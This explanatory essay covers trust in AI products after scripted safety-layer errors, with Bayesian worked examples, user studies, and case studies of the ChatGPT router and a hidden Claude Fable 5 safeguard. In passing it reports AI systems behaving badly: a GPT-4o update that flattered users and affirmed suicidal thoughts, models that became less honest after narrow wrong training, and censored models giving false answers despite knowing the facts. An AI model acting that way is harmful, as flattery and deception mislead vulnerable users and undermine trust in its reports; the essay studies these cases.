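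That suspicion need not extend to everything the assistant says. After a mistake, distrust spreads most easily to subjects that seem related, but after a self-serving lie, it may spread to any subject where the company has something to gain. None of these studies tested that difference. If it exists, the Ludlow user might believe the assistant about how long rice keeps but doubt it when it recommends a particular rice cooker.

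## How much distrust one scripted error warrants

A Ludlow user who believes the assistant about rice but doubts it about rice cookers may or may not be reasoning well. Experiments can measure how far trust falls after an error, but not how far it should fall. Working that out takes probability theory and estimates of how good the system was before the error and how likely the error was under each explanation. The figures in the example below are invented, so the exact percentages matter less than what changes them.

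### One wrong answer, step by step

Suppose an AI system is either sound, and gets 95% of its answers right, or unsound, and gets 70% right. The user can't tell which, but thinks there is an 80% chance that it is sound. Before seeing any errors, they should expect this accuracy:

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 76% + 14% = 90%

The user then sees one ordinary error, a wrong answer that the model generated itself. A sound system makes such an error 5% of the time, and an unsound one 30% of the time.

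| | Sound | Unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance before the error | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Chance of giving a wrong answer | 0.05 | 0.30 | – |
| The two multiplied | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Chance after the error (divided by 0.10) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The chance that the system is sound has halved, so the expected accuracy of its next answer is now:

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 38% + 42% = 80%

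Now suppose that a safety layer produced the error, and that it does so equally often in sound and unsound systems, say 2% of the time. Multiplying as before gives 0.016 for sound and 0.004 for unsound. The probability that the system is sound is then 0.016 ÷ 0.020, or 0.8, which is the figure the user started with, so expected accuracy stays at 90%. The result would be the same at a rate of 20%, because the error should change the user's estimate only if it is more common in one kind of system than in the other.

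Most users won't know which component was responsible. If, after seeing the error, they think it is equally likely to have come from the model or the layer, they should take the average:

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 90% = 85%

These odds apply to the particular sentence on the screen. Even a layer that rarely intervenes can be the likely source of a stiff line about location if the model would hardly ever write such a line.

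A fixed line that appears five times is still only one mistake, whereas a second ordinary error would reduce expected accuracy from 80% to 72.5%. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares two mathematical accounts of how trust in a source should change. One, by Olsson, treats several reports from the same source as independent, so it would wrongly count each repeat of the location line as new evidence.

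### Dividing the blame

Scientists face a similar problem when a prediction fails, because the prediction depends on a main theory and supporting assumptions, and the failure doesn't show which of them is wrong. Gershman (2018) explains in *How to never be wrong* how probability theory can divide the blame between them. Strevens (2001) argues in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* that the usual method begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution, and he offers another method.

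When a prediction fails, one of the assumptions behind it can deserve nearly all the blame. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, considers a nineteenth-century finding that Newton's theory did not fully explain why the moon seemed to be speeding up. He supposes that an astronomer was 90% sure of the theory and 60% sure that effects such as tidal friction were too small to matter. After the finding, the astronomer should still have been 89.7% sure of the theory, but only about 0.3% sure of the assumption about friction. Confidence in the theory should have barely fallen because nearly all its serious rivals also failed to explain the moon's motion.

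Dorling also tried starting with probabilities of 60% for the theory and 90% for the assumption. These fell to 56% and about 7%, so the assumption's probability dropped far more, even though it had started higher.

In the Ludlow case, "the model is sound" corresponds to Newton's theory, and "the model wrote everything on the screen" is the supporting assumption. Doubting the model helps explain the location line only if an unsound model would be more likely to produce it. A model that is bad at cooking questions isn't obviously more likely to deny knowing the user's town. If a hidden instruction required this denial, a good model might even follow it more reliably than a bad one. But if the user thinks weak models contradict themselves much more often than strong ones, the line does count against the model.

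### From one subject to another

In the worked example, a sound system is equally good at every subject, so an error about location reduces expected accuracy on rice by the full 10 points. In their experiment on grammar, travel and images, Biswas and colleagues instead assumed that a rational user starts afresh with each new task, which would make any carry-over between tasks a mistake.

That standard is too strict if models that are good at one subject tend to be good at others. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single underlying factor accounted for 79.4% of the variation in leading models' test scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found positive correlations between scores on every pair of six tests, though the correlation between writing code and hard general knowledge was only 0.04. Some of these correlations may be based on as few as five models, so they are imprecise.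 Still, a user who doesn't know how good a model is can reasonably trust it a little less on one subject after it fails at another.

The correlations come from comparing different models, so they matter less to someone who already knows that the product uses a leading one. They are also based on the models' own answers, so they give no reason to doubt the rice advice when the error is in a line that a rule inserted.

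### When wider distrust is reasonable

The layer's error left expected accuracy at 90% on the assumption that the layer was equally likely to fail in sound and unsound systems. That assumption may be wrong if the same careless team built both the layer and the model. Suppose 10% of sound systems contain a false fixed line, compared with 30% of unsound ones. The chance that this system is sound falls from 0.8 to 0.57, and expected accuracy falls to 84%, even if the user is certain that the layer wrote the line. If the figures were 5% and 30%, expected accuracy would fall to 80%, as it does after an ordinary error.

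One outdated line is weak evidence of carelessness, since a careful company with hundreds of messages could easily miss one. False notices on several subjects would be stronger evidence. People seem able to reason roughly this way. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how people revise their trust in sources that are independent or share a background. The results supported Bovens and Hartmann's account, the other one that Merdes and colleagues compare.

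A script that reveals a willingness to mislead warrants distrust on the subjects the company has a motive to lie about. Suppose the location line leaves the user thinking there is a 50% chance that the company misleads people about its use of data, and that the AI system of a company that does so answers correctly on that subject only half the time. Expected accuracy on questions about data is then 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%. On questions about rice, where the company has no motive to lie, it can stay at 90%. AI systems can be unreliable on particular subjects in this way. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) found that some Chinese models often give false answers on censored political topics although they hold the facts.

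Even about location, the user shouldn't believe the opposite of the fixed line. Merdes and colleagues distinguish a source whose reports are unrelated to the truth from a systematic liar, whose reports are evidence that the opposite is true. The fixed line is the first kind of source, because it appears whenever someone asks about location, whatever their settings.

Wider distrust is easier to justify when a falsehood comes from training than when an outer layer inserts it after the model has finished, because the inserted line doesn't change the model. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, trained small open models on wrong answers in narrow fields, then tested whether the models would contradict their own beliefs under pressure. After one model was trained on wrong maths, its honesty score on questions of fact fell from 56.9 to 34.3, though on one measure the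 wrong maths had the opposite effect. When the researchers mixed wrong medical answers into ordinary training data, scores on general-knowledge tests hardly changed, so a model can become less honest without becoming noticeably less capable. These were small models given deliberately bad data, but the experiment shows that a falsehood taught in one field can affect others.

A long record of correct answers reduces how much one error should lower trust. If the user had checked ten answers before the error and found them all right, expected accuracy would have risen to 94.7%. One ordinary error would then reduce it only to 93.3%, a fall of 1.4 points instead of 10. Gershman argues more generally that someone with good grounds for a belief can rationally change it very little after one contrary result. The record counts only if the user checked the answers, and it is weaker evidence if the company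 has since replaced the model.

But users can go too far in making excuses for a system they trust. Gershman recalls that the astronomer Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and astronomers then found Neptune. He later explained Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. Someone who blames a hidden filter for every bad answer will never find out that the model is poor.

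### One name on the screen

This assumes that users can at least consider whether a scripted line came from the software around the model. One objection is that users can't see the two separately, so they are right to treat the product as one speaker. Writing about consciousness in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, Khadangi (2026) suggests that a chatbot's apparent unity may come mainly from its interface. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), an essay on how people recognise an AI character, adds that telling the model apart from the software around it takes more technical understanding than most users plausibly have.

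A Canadian tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, accepted a similar argument about a company's website in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. The chatbot had also linked to a page on the site that ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said and that Moffatt could have found the correct information on that page.

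The tribunal rejected both arguments and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. It held that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website", and that a customer had no reason to know one part of the site was accurate and another was not. Air Canada did not say what kind of chatbot it used, so the false statement may or may not have been scripted.

The case only partly supports the one-speaker argument. The tribunal decided who was responsible for a false statement, and a company can be responsible for everything on its website even if some pages are more reliable than others. Moffatt had also relied on a statement that looked true, whereas the Ludlow user has just seen one that looks false. But the tribunal's reasoning seems to apply after a visible error too. If nothing distinguishes the parts of a product, a user who finds a mistake in one has little basis for trusting the others more.

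The strength of the argument therefore depends on what the product discloses. In the worked example, a user who has never heard of safety layers should attribute the error to the model and expect 80% accuracy. If a notice makes another user 90% sure that a filter wrote the line, that user should expect 89%. Both users have reasoned correctly about the same product from what they could see.

Baltes and colleagues describe a distinction from philosophy between well-grounded trust, which matches what the system can do, and justified trust, which rests on good evidence. Trust can be one without the other. The first user's lower trust is justified, but it is not well-grounded if the main model is as good as before.

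Disclosure also has limits, because the notice comes from the company that has just shown the user a false statement and may prefer to blame a filter rather than its main model. A user who thinks the notice is only 50% likely to be true should expect 85%.

### Calibrated and blanket distrust

Even when it is reasonable to treat the product as one speaker, one error doesn't justify distrusting everything it says. A user who blames the model entirely for the error should still expect 80% of its answers to be right. Calibrated distrust lowers the user's expectations by as much as the error justifies, and only on related subjects, while blanket distrust treats every answer as equally suspect, regardless of the error's subject or author.

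One error doesn't justify blanket distrust of a chatbot, because chatbots are neither always right nor answering at random. Blanket distrust would make sense under Bovens and Hartmann's account, which, as Merdes and colleagues describe it, assumes for simplicity that a reliable source is always right and an unreliable one reports at random. A single statement known to be false would then prove that the source is unreliable and that its other reports are worthless. In the worked example, even a user who became certain that the system was unsound should expect it to be right 70% of the time.

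People often react to errors less than this standard warrants. Biswas and colleagues, for example, measured an average adjustment half the size it should have been, but the adjustments were uneven. Their paper *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reports that 67.3% of the estimates didn't change at all after feedback, while the rest moved by close to the right amount. Participants may have rounded away small shifts in some of the unchanged estimates.

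Apparent overreactions can also shrink when other differences are taken into account. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined what people did on the next task after an AI system contradicted a view they held strongly and they barely changed their minds. They adjusted their estimates in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise, as if they had stopped listening. Once the researchers controlled for differences between participants, rounds and recommendations, the gap was less than one percentage point and no longer statistically significant.

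The earlier rough estimate was that the location line might lower confidence in the rice advice by 7 to 11 points. That drop would be about right for a new user who doesn't know safety layers exist and thinks a good assistant would be good at everything. It would be too large for someone who has checked the assistant's cooking advice many times or has good reason to think a filter wrote the line.

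## Whether people who lose trust stop relying on the system

The fourth premise holds only if doubt changes what people do, and a Ludlow user who doubts the advice about rice may still follow it. The experiments described so far had mixed results. Five confident errors made people bet less for the rest of a game, and strange mistakes led some parents to choose articles over a chatbot, but in the smart home experiment, large differences in trust came with no clear difference in use.

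No known study has measured reliance after a scripted error from a safety layer. The closest studies examine what people do with an AI system's answers after ordinary mistakes or mistakes they never notice, so the evidence is indirect.

### What people say about their own trust

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 187 users of large language models, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, about how hallucinations had affected their trust. Of these users, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor fall, and 31% a significant fall.

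Far fewer people described a change in use. Two said they had cut back, and some others had returned to ordinary web searches. One participant had become a bit suspicious but wrote, "I still don't use ChatGPT any less". These comments were answers to open questions, so other people may have cut back without mentioning it.

Some participants adjusted their trust to the stakes. One trusted the information completely when a mistake wouldn't matter, but only 70% to 80% when it had to be correct. Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations lead people to recalibrate their trust rather than distrust everything.

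That conclusion rests on self-reports collected at one time, in the winter of 2024–25. Only 68% of people were sure they had encountered a hallucination, so some of those whose trust was unchanged may have had nothing to react to. When describing their habits, 38% said they always verified what a model told them, 51% said they sometimes did and 11% said they never did, but some who said they always checked contradicted themselves by also saying they accepted summaries unchecked.

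A few participants lost trust only when they saw an example of a hallucination in the survey. One wrote, "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". This is very close to the strong version of the claim, because one visible error made the participant doubt every answer. Another wondered about giving up ChatGPT, but the survey had no follow-up to show whether they did.

### Five conversations with an adviser

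*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Jones and colleagues, describes four experiments that measured behaviour directly. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

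The adviser was usually an AI model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, whether true or false. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how many people switched to its answer. These are the results for AI advisers that argued their case in conversation:

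| Experiment | Told the right answer after each conversation? | How sure people were before the fifth conversation | Switched if adviser had been right 4 times out of 4 | Right 2 out of 4 | Right 0 out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |

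The 123 students in the first experiment learned the right answer after every conversation, so those with the worst adviser had seen it fail four times in a row. They rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% followed it on the last question. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, since the students were unsure of their own answers. Even allowing for that, many took advice from an adviser they didn't trust.

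In the second experiment, another 128 students received no feedback, and the adviser's record made no difference to whether they followed its advice. They still had some sense of its quality, because they said the adviser with the perfect record had been wrong less often than the others.

In the third experiment, the researchers gave each of 420 students a final question that the student had already answered correctly and confidently, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had received feedback, 67% switched to the wrong answer when the adviser had a perfect record, compared with 21% when it had always been wrong. Among those who had received no feedback, 38% switched when the adviser had a perfect record and 48% when it had always been wrong. That difference was not statistically significant, so without feedback a bad record did not clearly make the adviser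 more or less persuasive.

The fourth experiment compared AI and human advisers, using adults recruited online. In the first conversation, before the advisers had a track record, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50%. By the last conversation, after four correct answers, the AI persuaded 90%. This increase was not significant, although a comparison the researchers added later suggested some gain. They conclude that trust in these systems "is lost rather than gained".

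All this happened in one sitting, and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they may have tried less hard to resist the advice than they would over a medical or financial decision. The worst adviser was also far less reliable than any product people would choose to use, but that makes it harder to believe that one false sentence about location would make a user stop relying on a system. Most people still followed the adviser on questions they couldn't answer themselves, even after four confirmed failures out of four, and people usually consult a chatbot about such questions.

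### Errors that users see and errors that they miss

People can reject a wrong answer without thinking less of the adviser who gave it. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when participants without feedback disagreed with the adviser, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% of the time if it was false, so they were evidently resisting some of the falsehoods. Yet those who had resisted a bad adviser were no more wary of it in the final conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were confident enough to keep their own answers, but needed someone to confirm the errors before concluding that the adviser was unreliable.

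A visible scripted error comes with evidence that it is wrong. In the Ludlow case, that evidence is the walking route. The location line therefore resembles the feedback in the experiments, and it could reduce reliance more than a subtle mistake in the rice advice, even though the rice mistake could make someone ill. The resemblance is only partial, because the feedback exposed up to four errors on the same kind of question that came next, while the location line exposes one error on a different subject.

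Contradictions are among the easier errors to notice. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked 800 people to read one AI explanation each, in which a model gave its reasons for judging some behaviour acceptable or unacceptable. Some explanations were sound. In others the researchers had planted a contradiction, invented a detail or removed an important step. Participants said whether they saw an error, then rated from 1 to 7 whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements:

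| Explanation | Said it contained an error | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 16% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 2.22 |

Trust fell most after the errors that people noticed most often. But the researchers had asked everyone to look for errors before rating their trust, which probably made the errors reduce trust more than they would in ordinary reading. Participants also never had to decide whether to use the system again.

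When people miss the errors, reliance can stay high. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Participants could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly instructed to be right on some questions and wrong on others. They consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, people with the assistant were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also raised their confidence, even when it had misled them.

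Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. Tangermann reports in *Alarming Study Finds That Most People Just Do What ChatGPT Tells Them* that, in one experiment with 359 people, participants who consulted the assistant followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. These figures exclude questions on which people chose not to consult the assistant, so they give more weight to people already inclined to rely on it. Paying people for right answers and giving them feedback after each question weakened the pattern but did not remove it.

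"Surrender" may be too harsh a word for some of this behaviour. Someone who can't solve a puzzle but knows from experience that chatbots usually can will do well on average by taking the chatbot's answer. That person is misled only because the researchers made the assistant much worse than familiar chatbots. Still, the experiments show that seeing a wrong answer does little to make people doubt it.

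Reliance therefore seems to depend much more on the errors people can see than on how many errors there are. One plainly false notice in a product with excellent answers could reduce reliance more than many subtle mistakes in a product with tidy notices.

### Algorithm aversion, then and now

Older research suggested that people give up on machines quickly. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published experiments in which people could bet money on forecasts by a statistical model or a person, such as forecasts of how well business students would do. Participants who had first seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it do better than the person. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. If it applied fully to chatbots, one visible error could be enough to make people switch to a worse source.

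In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore described the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, after finding that people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings are compatible because Logg's participants had generally not seen the algorithm fail. People may start with a high opinion of a machine and lower it once they see a mistake, which is roughly what Jones and colleagues found with AI advisers. Dietvorst and colleagues also reported in 2018 that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Chatbot users can always adjust an answer by editing it or asking again.

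The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues compared AI and human advisers. In the last conversation, an AI adviser that had been wrong twice persuaded 55% of participants, compared with 90% for one that had always been right. For human advisers, the figures were 45% and 51%, too close to count as a real difference. Errors therefore reduced the AI's persuasiveness more, as algorithm aversion would predict. But even after two confirmed failures out of four, the AI was no less persuasive than a person with the same record.

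The two kinds of experiment also asked people to make different decisions. Dietvorst's participants had to choose a forecaster and stay with that choice, so a small loss of confidence could make them choose the other one. People who use chatbots mostly decide one answer at a time, and each answer comes with new reasons to believe it. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, after feedback that the adviser had always been wrong, 21% of participants who heard its arguments followed it, compared with 6% of those who saw only its answer. A user who has decided to be careful may therefore still find the next answer convincing. The result doesn't prove that conversation makes people more likely to keep following a bad adviser after they learn its record, because the answer alone had persuaded fewer people from the start.

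### Whether a visible error could do some good

If people start out relying on AI systems too much, and the errors they miss don't correct this, a harmless, visible error might be useful. It would remind users that the system can be wrong before they depend on it for something important.

The adviser experiments give some support to the idea that reliable service can make the first serious mistake more dangerous. In the first experiment, an adviser that had been right four times persuaded 96% of people to give a wrong answer on the last question, while one that had been wrong twice persuaded 71%. These groups had only 24 and 21 people. In the third, the adviser with a perfect record misled 67% of people who had received proof of that record, compared with 38% of those who hadn't.

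People may also act on advice they doubt. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025), 15 people set up a computer with help from a chatbot that gave good security advice on the first three tasks and bad advice on the last two. Eight followed all of the bad advice and four followed some, though the instructions had told them to base their decisions on what the chatbot said. A visible slip during the first three tasks might have made them more careful, but nobody tested that.

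The objection is that users may check the wrong answers. Suppose an assistant gives a user 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and the location line prompts the user to check 20 they would otherwise have accepted. If they choose the 20 at random and each check takes two minutes, they will spend 40 minutes and find two errors on average. That time is well spent if one of the errors concerns a dose of medicine, but not if both concern film trivia. If they could pick out the 20 riskiest answers, they might find six errors in the same time. But if they check mainly what the assistant says about personal data, because the false line was about that, they might find none.

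Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded what people check when they are free to look anything up. Their 199 participants answered six difficult factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question and was wrong half the time. Participants could also click a button to search the web, and a browser extension recorded which sites they opened.

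Most people had a fixed habit: 82 opened at least one non-AI website for every one of the six questions, and 63 never opened any. People were no more or less likely, by any measurable amount, to check the chatbot's answer when it was wrong. Those who trusted chatbots more checked other sources less, and people were more likely to visit ordinary websites when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. Participants didn't learn which answers were wrong, so the study can't show how a visible error would change these habits. But it suggests that a scripted error would have little effect on people at either extreme, since some already check everything and others seem disinclined to check at all.

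Checking answers on more ordinary websites did not make people more accurate. People who tended to consult other AI tools did better, but a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they consulted more of them, so the advantage may come from the sort of person who does this. Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which websites disagree, so looking up something like how long cooked rice keeps should be easier.

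People who doubted the chatbot also rejected more of its correct answers. When the chatbot was wrong, a rise of one standard deviation in how hard people thought the question was for it went with odds of finding the right answer about 2.5 times as high. When the chatbot was right, the same rise went with odds almost four-fifths lower. People rated the difficulty after answering, so some may have called a question hard because they had already found a source that disagreed with the chatbot. Even so, general suspicion seems to be a poor way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

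A visible error could also give users a false idea of what errors look like. The location line is stiff and contradicts something on the screen. Someone who learns to watch for that will still miss an omission in a fluent answer, as 61% of Park's participants failed to notice a missing step. For example, advice on storing rice can leave out the need to cool it quickly without saying anything false.

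The benefit is therefore most likely for people who check some answers but not others. About half of the participants in the survey by Ryser and colleagues described themselves this way, and a quarter of all participants said they decided whether to check based on the consequences of a mistake. It is worthwhile for such a person to take a minute to confirm the advice about rice after seeing the location line, but the line does some harm if it makes them stop asking an assistant that is right about food 95% of the time and rely on a worse guess instead, even though the error itself is harmless.

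## What this means for the design of safety layers

Developers can choose whether a safety layer acts openly, what text it displays and who appears to have written it. OpenAI had to defend such choices publicly in September 2025, and Anthropic did in June 2026. The complaints were about hidden changes to answers, not false statements on the screen, so both cases are only indirect evidence of how users react to scripted errors.

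### The ChatGPT router

In spring 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT more flattering, and the chatbot sometimes affirmed destructive emotions, including suicidal thoughts. OpenAI withdrew the update. The Decoder reported that in September the company described a new safeguard for moments of "acute distress", a router that would send sensitive conversations to a more careful model.

Later that month, users noticed that the router was also redirecting much milder messages. According to lex-au's technical review, harmless emotional or personal messages often triggered the switch, as did questions about the chatbot's persona or awareness.

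Nick Turley of OpenAI then published an explanation, which Willison (2025) posted on 28 September. Turley compared the router to the way ChatGPT already sent questions that need more thought to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The aim was to treat sensitive topics "with extra care" and keep every answer in line with the Model Spec.

Many of the complaints came from paying subscribers who had picked a model but got answers from another. They couldn't turn the router off, and TechRadar noted that it wasn't clear when the switches happened. One subscriber called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater". Other critics found the router patronising, or thought it blurred the line between protecting children and restricting everyone.

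OpenAI later removed the router for many people, but apparently for other reasons. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, it did so four months after launching GPT-5, for free users and those on the $5 plan. The router had been sending more of their questions to reasoning models, which cost more to run and can take minutes to answer. A source familiar with the matter said this had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users.

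The safety routing disappeared for these users as well. OpenAI justified this by saying that its new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety tests. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the router, although paying customers had been among its loudest critics. The only sign that users changed their behaviour was the fall in daily use, which the source attributed to slow answers, not distrust.

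### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using Claude's outputs to train a competing model). In its launch post, Anthropic said an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer any request the classifiers flagged, and users would see a notice each time. It expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also admitted that the classifiers were stricter than ideal and would catch some harmless requests.

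On the same day, Anthropic published a 319-page system card, a document about the model's safety and abilities. It disclosed another safeguard, which covered work on building leading AI models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as writing that this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make its answers less effective by altering the prompt or the model's internal workings. The company said it was concerned about speeding up AI development at other companies that might not take similar precautions.

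Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several of them. Nathan Lambert, who builds open AI models and writes Interconnects, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour.

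By 10 June Anthropic had told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, and warned that users might see more false positives (harmless requests that a classifier flags by mistake). The next day, Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduced a longer statement, according to which flagged requests about AI development would now go to Opus 4.8, with a notice every time.

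Anthropic revised its system card on 11 June to match. It changed its safeguards again when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

### Hidden or visible

Anthropic gave practical reasons for originally choosing a hidden safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can target fewer requests, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives. It had estimated that the hidden version would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

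The argument against hiding a safeguard is that people who know it exists may suspect it in any answer. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts Anthropic's reasoning about false positives but thinks the company overlooked this problem. He compares a hidden safeguard that weakens 0.03% of answers with a visible one that sends 0.3% of requests to Opus. If users of the hidden version worry about 3% of their requests, they will doubt 100 times as many answers as it weakens, and ten times as many as the visible one would send to Opus.

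These figures are hypothetical, but they show what the choice depends on. Suppose a weakened answer harms a user as much as a switch to Opus does. The hidden version then does more harm overall if worrying about whether an answer is genuine harms a user more than about a tenth as much as a switch. A user who only wonders about this briefly may be harmed less than that, while one who repeats the work with another company's model is probably harmed more.

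The people most affected had good reason to be suspicious. Anthropic expected the affected requests to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent average traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, the safeguard would have weakened the responses to at least 30% of their requests. They probably sent much more than average, which would make the share smaller. Even so, a researcher at one of them couldn't rely on the overall figure of 0.03% of requests.

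A visible notice also makes the answers without a notice more trustworthy. If Fable's users see a notice whenever Opus takes over, they can assume that Fable wrote the rest. With a hidden safeguard, any disappointing answer might have been deliberately weakened. Mowshowitz noted that many people on Twitter were already confident that the true rate was far above 0.03%.

Lambert's reaction fits this argument. He accepted that Anthropic had the right to use the visible filters, though they could frustrate users. He asked why the company hadn't used the same approach for AI research. But the hidden safeguard made him doubt the company's other safety policies. When Anthropic reversed its decision, he praised the quick change but wrote on Interconnects that it "does not fully address the trust that has been broken".

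Online complaints don't measure what users in general think. The people quoted about Fable were mostly AI researchers and policy experts, whose own work the safeguard might have affected. ChatGPT's critics were unusual too, if The Decoder is right that most users don't know there are different models. Both cases show that a hidden layer can provoke strong distrust in some people, but they don't show how common it is.

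Developers also can't make every restriction visible. Mowshowitz points out that every AI company's training makes some replies less likely in ways users can't see. But training affects everyone who uses a model, and outsiders can test the result. Fable's hidden safeguard singled out particular requests, so a reviewer's good experience with the model was little evidence of how it would answer a researcher. This is a reason to give priority to notices about changes to individual requests.

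The drawback of visible notices depends on the user's work. A home user may hardly ever see one, but some programmers could see one every day. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a test of practical computing tasks in which a classifier stopped Fable in 20.9% of attempts and Opus finished the task. Fable's average score was 84.3%, compared with 88% without these safeguards.

### Giving the layer its own label

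A notice can make clear that the main model didn't write a message. In the smart home, four voices seemed to help people judge the rooms separately, while different colours and shapes did little to help them judge the drones separately. In addition to a coloured border, a safety layer may therefore need its own name and a place outside the conversation.

The notice should probably avoid "I". People were less likely to form a single opinion of the "black box" in the maths experiment than of Morgan. A short, impersonal notice from the app would also be harder to mistake for the assistant's own opinion.

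Anthropic's fallback notice does much of this, and the user still gets an answer. Anthropic calls this "a far better experience than an outright refusal", but the launch post includes no user data to support that.

The Ludlow user could see a labelled notice in a box under the app's name: "An automatic privacy filter stopped the assistant's reply. If you share your location with this app, the assistant may receive the name of your town." The box would link to the location settings. The user may still be annoyed that the filter stopped a reasonable question, but the notice doesn't contradict the walking route.

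A label gives users a reason to treat the product as more than one speaker, but the gauge studies suggest it won't fully stop distrust from spreading. The label also directs blame towards the company that built the filter, which is accurate but could lower trust in the model too.

### Fixed text that stays true

A label doesn't help if the text beneath it is false. The old line, "I can't see your location", depends on several facts that its writer couldn't know. The user may have turned on location sharing, the developer may have added the user's town to the model's instructions, the app may have saved it from an earlier chat, or the user may have typed it. The line is true only if none of these happened.

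The safest fixed sentences describe what the layer has just done. "An automatic privacy filter stopped the assistant's reply" is always true if the software displays it only after the filter has acted. The sentence about the town is also true for everyone, because it begins with "if" and says "may". But a sentence about the assistant's knowledge or abilities can become false when a user changes a setting or a developer adds a feature.

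Names can also become outdated. Anthropic designed Fable's apps to fall back to the most recent Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch. A notice with that name hard-coded would be wrong as soon as a newer Opus took over. Software can avoid this by filling in the name of the model that answered.

When a classifier blocks a request, the explanation should claim only what the classifier can detect. It detects a resemblance to harmful requests, but it can't determine why a person is asking. "This question resembles requests that our security filter blocks" is true even when the filter has made a mistake, whereas "This request is dangerous" may not be. The notice could also include Anthropic's admission that its classifiers catch harmless requests, so that a user with an innocent question doesn't feel accused.

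No known experiment has tested whether such wording protects trust, but it removes the contradiction that users can see in the location line. The main drawback is maintenance, because someone has to be responsible for each sentence, list the facts it depends on and recheck it whenever the product changes. A company with hundreds of messages in dozens of languages might do better to delete most of them.

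True wording can also be less popular with users. A developer who wants to protect users from a violent partner could replace the flat denial with "This assistant doesn't answer questions about where a phone has been", which is true for everyone and reveals nothing. But this means that the assistant won't answer, not that it can't, and Pasch's results suggest that users would like it less. Developers may be tempted to write "can't" instead, a false statement that users could catch.

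### Letting the model answer

The alternative is to let the main model reply instead of using fixed text. The model can see the rest of the conversation, so it can avoid contradicting what it said two messages earlier. If the developer also gives it an accurate account of the data it has received, it could tell the Ludlow user, "The app gave me your town from your phone's settings, so I started the walk there." That answers the question, and the user can check it against the settings.

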